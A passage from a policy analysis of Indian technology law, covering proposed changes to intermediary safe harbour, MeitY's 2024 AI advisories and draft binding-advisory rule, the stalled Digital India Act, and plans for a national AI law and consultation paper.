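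The argument is good but incomplete. If a platform shows a false accusation to two million people because outrage keeps them watching, it has done more than store the accusation. But almost every service ranks posts, even if it only lists the newest first. Spam filters suppress posts, as does the automated screening for unlawful deepfakes that the 2026 rules require. Unless the amendment made an exception, a platform could lose its protection by using tools the government told it to use.

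The other objection is that platforms would remove too much. In *Safe harbour protection*, Sachin Dhawan makes this argument about the DIA itself and recommends keeping safe harbour because it gives platforms a chance to remove unlawful posts before becoming liable for them. Without it, a company risks a lawsuit by leaving up a doubtful post but usually loses nothing by deleting a lawful one. Access Now, a digital rights group, said an earlier reported plan to strip large platforms of immunity would "tip the scales in favour of censorship".

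In 2011 Rishabh Dara, a researcher working with the Centre for Internet and Society, sent deliberately flawed takedown notices to seven intermediaries. Six of them removed more than they needed to, even though they had a statutory safe harbour. The sample was small, and the companies were not today's giants.

Supporters of the proposal could answer that a platform worried about liability could leave a doubtful post on its author's page and stop recommending it. That would work if the law imposed liability only for promotion, which is unclear from the reports. It would still hurt speakers, since a small news site that disappears from everyone's feed loses most of its readers.

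The politics make these risks harder to dismiss. In July 2026 Facebook briefly withheld a video posted by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and in August a parliamentary committee warned that Meta could lose safe harbour unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Section 79 provides no such ground for removing protection, because it concerns liability for content a platform carries, not content it takes down. Free Press Journal, citing The Indian Express, also reports that some in the establishment worried about algorithms amplifying opposition voices over official messages. These events do not refute the argument about ranking, but they are a reason for courts, rather than ministers or committees, to decide when a platform loses protection.

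The Supreme Court of India has suggested a different approach, in which platforms would face proportionate penalties, including fines, and lose safe harbour only as a last resort. Its order on child sexual abuse material, *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish on 15 October, 2026* (2026), has a section on the need to "move beyond Section 79". According to Free Press Journal's summary, the Court considered the loss of safe harbour too drastic for routine failures and too weak against persistent ones.

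Fining platforms for specific failures looks better than withdrawing safe harbour entirely, because a regulator could punish a platform for a bad complaints system without making it liable for every post. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly keeps conditional immunity for hosts, makes the largest platforms assess the risks of their recommendation systems, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. India would still need an independent body to impose the fines.

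### One deepfake by three routes

Suppose somebody makes a realistic, defamatory video that falsely shows a head teacher taking a bribe. Whether the company involved can rely on section 79 depends on how the video reaches people.

| Route | Section 79 now | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Carried in a private message | Protected | Protected |
| Promoted by a feed | Probably protected until a court order, an official notice or a valid complaint goes unanswered | Not protected |
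| Generated by a chatbot | Probably not protected | Probably no change |

The messaging service has the easiest case for safe harbour. The sender chooses the recipient and the service alters nothing, so it passes the second test, and officials have said they would exempt such services. It is unsettled whether "peer-to-peer" would include a group of a thousand people or a public channel on the same app. Safe harbour does not stop the government from blocking a service. Narayan recounts in *No Safe Harbour* that Telegram was unavailable in India for six days in June 2026 and that the Delhi High Court upheld the ban.

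The present law leaves open whether a feed that recommends the video "selects" its receivers or the information itself. Delhi High Court rulings on related points lend some support to both sides. The court held in 2016 that MySpace did not modify users' content by automatically changing its format and adding advertisements, and in 2020, in a case about Amazon, it refused to read a distinction between active and passive intermediaries into section 79. In 2023 it treated Google as an active participant in its advertising business, so Google could lose protection. None of these cases concerned a social media feed. The head teacher's quickest remedy is to complain of impersonation, after which the platform has two hours to act.

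Under the November proposal, she could sue the platform without contacting it first, but she would still have to prove her case. Criminal defamation in India requires intent, knowledge or reason to believe that the statement will harm someone's reputation, which is hard to show when software promoted the video before any employee saw it. It is also unclear from the reports whether the platform would be liable when a viewer finds the video by searching for her name, or only when the platform shows it in the feed.

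The chatbot's maker has the weakest claim to safe harbour, because its own system produced the video. It could argue that the user designed the fake and the software only carried out instructions, and Prasada's reply does not rule this out. Even without safe harbour, the company may have a defence if the chatbot gave the video only to the user who ordered it, because nobody had yet been deceived. Most of the damage comes when the user posts the video. If the 2026 rules apply to the company, it must still label the video and try to prevent unlawful ones.

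The November proposal concerns social networks and users' posts, so it would probably not change how the law treats a standalone chatbot. It could affect one built into a social network, such as Grok on X. If Grok made the fake video in a public reply and X's feed then promoted it, the same service would have generated the video and chosen its audience. X would have trouble calling itself an intermediary for that video under either version of the law.

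## Why no bill has appeared, and the advisories and rules used instead

The November proposal would amend the IT Act, which MeitY had planned to replace. Chandrasekhar announced that plan in April 2022 at Bennett University, where he said that 22 years on the internet were like four or five centuries and that work on a new Digital India Act would begin "very soon", according to Tech Observer's *Digital India Act to encompass modern digital ecosystem and cyberspace needs*.

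### Promises and postponements

The DIA got furthest in 2023, when the government held consultations in March and May. It did not publish a draft afterwards, although its Digital India website carries an undated headline in which Chandrasekhar says the draft "is ready, will be out soon".

On 6 December 2023, in remarks carried by Rediff's *Digital India Act Delay* (2023), Chandrasekhar said again that the draft was ready but that the government would probably not manage to pass it before the general election due the following spring. He said the Prime Minister insisted on extensive consultation over every digital law, and too little time remained. He also complained that the IT Act doesn't even contain the word "internet", but the amended Act does, because its definition of an intermediary names internet service providers. He expected the government to notify the DPDP Rules by early January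 2024, but it did so about 22 months later.

Chandrasekhar, the minister who had promoted the DIA most, lost his race in the 2024 election and left the government. In January 2025 S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary and most senior civil servant, said in an interview that the existing legal framework for AI and intermediaries was satisfactory for the moment (Grover, 2025, *Will not rush in bringing Digital India Act*). By December 2025, Singh was describing the DIA as stalled.

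Officials have therefore given two public reasons. The first, too little time for consultation, explains the delay up to the election but not the years since. It is also hard to reconcile with a finished draft, because publishing the draft would have been the obvious way to start consulting. The second, that existing law is good enough, could explain a much longer delay, but it contradicts the seven complaints in MeitY's own slides.

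Outside observers have suggested other reasons why no bill has appeared. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, drew on seventeen anonymous interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars and found a divided government. MeitY preferred light regulation, while one official who helped frame AI policy thought the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks. The paper also reported that MeitY was considering amendments to the IT Act, which would take less time than passing the DIA.

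The second finding probably explains more. Disagreement over AI would not have stopped MeitY from going ahead with a better system for online disputes, for example, but a quicker route to most of what it wanted would have made the whole DIA less urgent. A partner at the law firm JSA, quoted in its *India chalks out a roadmap for AI, notifies rules for DPDP Act* (2025), said that India's reliance on existing laws for AI "appears to be a deliberate policy choice". He may be right, but he was inferring this from the government's actions, and no official has said that MeitY dropped the DIA on purpose.

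### The advisories of March 2024

While the DIA was delayed, MeitY responded to AI by sending advisories to platforms. It sent advisories about deepfakes in November and December 2023, and a far more ambitious one on 1 March 2024. Shortly before the March advisory, Google's Gemini chatbot had answered the question "Is Modi a fascist?" in a way that Chandrasekhar called a direct violation of the rules for intermediaries and of criminal law (Sinha 2024, *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*). An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the March advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea.

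The letter, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms". Its main demands were these:

- Platforms could offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI to Indian users only with the government's "explicit permission".
- They had to label the output of such systems as possibly fallible or unreliable, and could use a consent pop-up to warn users.
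- Their systems, including any AI, must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections.
- Any content they helped to create that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake needed a label or permanent metadata to make it traceable.

MeitY wanted compliance "with immediate effect" and a report within 15 days. It did not explain how to apply for permission, who would decide or how long a decision would take.

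The ministry cited the due diligence duties in the IT Rules as the advisory's legal basis, particularly rule 3(1)(b), which lists the kinds of content that platforms must make reasonable efforts to keep out. Those duties support the part of the advisory about unlawful content but not the permission requirement, because neither the IT Rules nor the Act requires a company to seek approval before it launches software. Sinha pointed out that MeitY named no power to demand prior approval, and that the law does not define "unreliable" AI. Since every language model makes mistakes, a literal reading of the advisory would require permission for all of them.

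The warning about penalties was also weaker than it looked, because MeitY threatened prosecution for breaches of the IT Act or the IT Rules, which could already be prosecuted, and not for ignoring the advisory.

Ministers then narrowed the advisory in public statements without changing its text. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only "significant" platforms needed permission and that start-ups did not, according to ThePrint's *Govt clarifies on advisory asking companies to seek nod for AI platforms*. He called the process an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister above him, limited the advisory by sector instead, saying it was aimed at AI for social media, not at farming or health care, as *India advises pre-approval for new AI deployments by tech firms* reported.

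A start-up building a social media chatbot would have been exempt under the first statement but not under the second. The insurance argument also has a problem, because nothing in the IT Act lets a ministry's permission block a consumer's lawsuit. Sinha asked why, if permission did give that protection, start-ups should go without it.

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) shows that the new version dropped the permission requirement and the status report but kept the duties to label unreliable AI and warn users. As quoted by Nordot, it said companies should offer under-tested models "only after appropriately labelling" their possible fallibility. It also covered content that was unlawful under any Indian law. It applied to all intermediaries and platforms, so it did not include Chandrasekhar's exemption for start-ups. This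 mattered less to start-ups than it would have two weeks earlier, because they no longer needed permission and a warning label costs little.

*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the quick reversal as evidence that the government is agile. MeitY corrected its mistake quickly, whereas a bad clause in an Act could have lasted for years. But start-ups spotted the problem within days, so a short consultation would probably have caught it. MeitY had not published either advisory online, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches*.

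According to the same report, the ministry conceded that the first advisory was not legally binding, but still required companies to comply and called it the "future of regulation". Lawyers mostly agreed that it was not binding. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, states that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight* was more tentative, because MeitY had reminded platforms of the due diligence on which their safe harbour depends. A court might treat an advisory as some evidence of what a diligent platform should do, but would not have to. In November 2024, Mohanty and Sahu described the second advisory as still in force, to the extent that an advisory can be.

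### A rule that would make advisories binding

Two years later, on 30 March 2026, MeitY tried to remove the doubt by proposing a new rule 3(4) in the IT Rules. According to the summary in MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), the rule would make obeying the ministry's advisories, guidelines and similar documents part of an intermediary's due diligence under section 79. A platform that ignored an advisory could then lose safe harbour.

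JSA (2026) advised companies to set up a formal process for receiving and reviewing such letters, because complying with them would become a legal duty rather than a response to "reputational pressure". Khaitan & Co (2026) called the proposal a potentially significant shift. ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026) reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to a "sweeping power" to issue binding instruments.

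As JSA reads the draft, a direction must be in writing, give its legal basis and be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules. A company could ask a High Court to review a direction that went beyond these limits, under Article 226 of the Constitution. If rule 3(4) had been in force in March 2024, MeitY would have had to find a legal basis for its permission system, and it would have struggled. But a platform that refused to comply would have risked losing its safe harbour if the court sided with MeitY, so many would have applied for permission instead.

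It is also unclear whether MeitY has the power to make this rule. Section 79 requires intermediaries to follow the guidelines that the government "prescribes", and the IT Act defines prescribing as making rules, which then go before Parliament. Rule 3(4) would let the ministry issue further binding guidelines without putting them before Parliament. MeitY could answer that its letters would only explain how to carry out existing rules. That would fairly describe a letter that clarifies how to count a three-hour deadline, but not one that introduces a licence for chatbots.

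The rule still seems to be a draft. In May an official told ThePrint that MeitY had reviewed all of the 4,000 to 7,000 emails it had received about the wider package of amendments and should notify the final rules by the end of the month, but it did not do so. On 22 August Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry "may move to separately notify" the part about advisories, which is more tentative than the headline. No notification is known to have followed by early December.

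### One warning label in three legal forms

The duty to label unreliable AI output shows how much it matters which type of document contains a duty. Suppose a company launches a tax chatbot without warning users that its answers may be wrong, and a shopkeeper who relies on it underpays his tax.

| | Advisory | Rule | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the duty | MeitY, by letter | The government, using a power in the IT Act | Parliament |
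| What a company must show to defeat it | MeitY had no power to create it | The rule goes beyond the IT Act or violates the Constitution | The Act violates the Constitution |
| What a breach costs | Nothing directly | Safe harbour, and possibly a small penalty | Whatever Parliament decides |

The duty is currently set out in an advisory, so the company faces no penalty for leaving out the warning. The shopkeeper might sue under consumer law and cite the advisory to show that the company should have known better, but he would have to persuade the court. If a company challenges the advisory in the High Court, MeitY can reply that it isn't binding and that there is nothing to strike down.

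A rule would be easier to challenge than an advisory and harder to ignore. But its main sanction would be the loss of safe harbour, which probably does not protect a chatbot's own answers anyway, so the company would risk very little. Section 45 of the IT Act sets a general penalty for breaking rules that have none of their own, but the maximum is ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees), a tiny amount for a large company. The advisory would have the same weakness if rule 3(4) made it binding. The labelling rules of February 2026, which Freshfields describes, do not help the shopkeeper because they do not cover written answers.

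Only an Act could comfortably attach a serious fine to the missing label, entitle the shopkeeper to compensation and cover companies that are not intermediaries. It could also define "unreliable", which MeitY never has. But a badly designed duty in an Act would be hard to remove. MeitY dropped its permission system in two weeks. If that system had been in an Act, Parliament would have had to pass an amendment to remove it, and a court could not have struck it down simply for going beyond the IT Act.

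### Whether existing law is enough

For several years the government maintained that existing law could deal with such gaps. The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 state this view most fully. In them, a committee set up by MeitY concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. It proposed measures that did not bind companies: seven principles, one of them "innovation over restraint", voluntary commitments by industry, a group to coordinate ministries, and a national database of AI incidents. But the committee accepted that some laws needed changing, and wanted the IT Act to classify AI systems more clearly.

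Mint's *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) welcomed the Guidelines but said their results would show whether India needed an AI bill. In December, Krishnan still preferred to avoid a new law unless it was absolutely necessary, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations* (2025).

Six months later the position had changed. In June 2026 Vaishnaw said that India needed a new law because Parliament had written the IT Act for a time very unlike the age of AI, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026). Chandrasekhar had made a similar argument for the DIA in 2022. On 3 July Krishnan said, "We may need to make a new law", as quoted in Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026). On 9 July he said that the government would start consulting and drafting, according to a July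 edition of IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

Krishnan did not think the earlier position had been a mistake. He told reporters that existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about AI, which the government had dealt with by making new rules under it. But if the ministry had to write new duties on labelling and takedowns, the law as it stood was not enough, even if the Act itself did not change.

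The claim is strongest when someone uses AI to do something already illegal. A fraudster who clones a man's voice to empty his mother's bank account is guilty of cheating, regardless of the software used. The claim is much weaker when nobody intended harm. India has no general law that requires developers to test powerful models before release, or that divides responsibility between the company that built a model and the hospital that uses it. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the IT Act's categories, when applied to AI, were "being stretched too thin".

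Still, a gap in the law does not show that India needs one large AI statute. In 2024 Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that it did not need one for the time being, although their interviewees disagreed about how far current laws could go. AI has changed quickly in the two years since, and that agreement may not have lasted. Amendments to banking, medical and product safety law could close many of the gaps, but the promise that existing law would be enough has made it easy to put off writing them.

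### The consultation paper on AI

On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw said the government would publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. The paper would cover safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and retraining for workers (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). Vaishnaw wanted industry to take "the primary responsibility" for dealing with the risks. He argued that law alone could not regulate AI and called for a "techno-legal" approach. He said the paper would "form the basis for the regulations" (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026).

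The deadline may have been optimistic from the start. Vaishnaw said "I'll request the department to come out with" the paper, which suggests that the work had not got very far. On 23 October he promised a consultation in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), but no paper had appeared by the end of the month.

*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 6 December 2026) gave the ministry's explanation in its headline and linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption. Those concerns probably include the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that they were restricting access to the findings.

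MeitY has a reasonable case for a short delay. A paper concerned mainly with deepfakes would look out of date if AI could soon threaten the encryption that protects bank payments. But waiting for advanced models to stop developing would take a long time, and MeitY can use a consultation paper to ask about questions it has not settled, so uncertainty about the technology is also a reason to publish.

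No official is known to have linked the paper to the DIA, but a commentator in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) suggested in June that the government might make the AI law part of its long-planned overhaul of the IT Act. Vaishnaw has spoken only of a new AI law, which could leave the IT Act in place.
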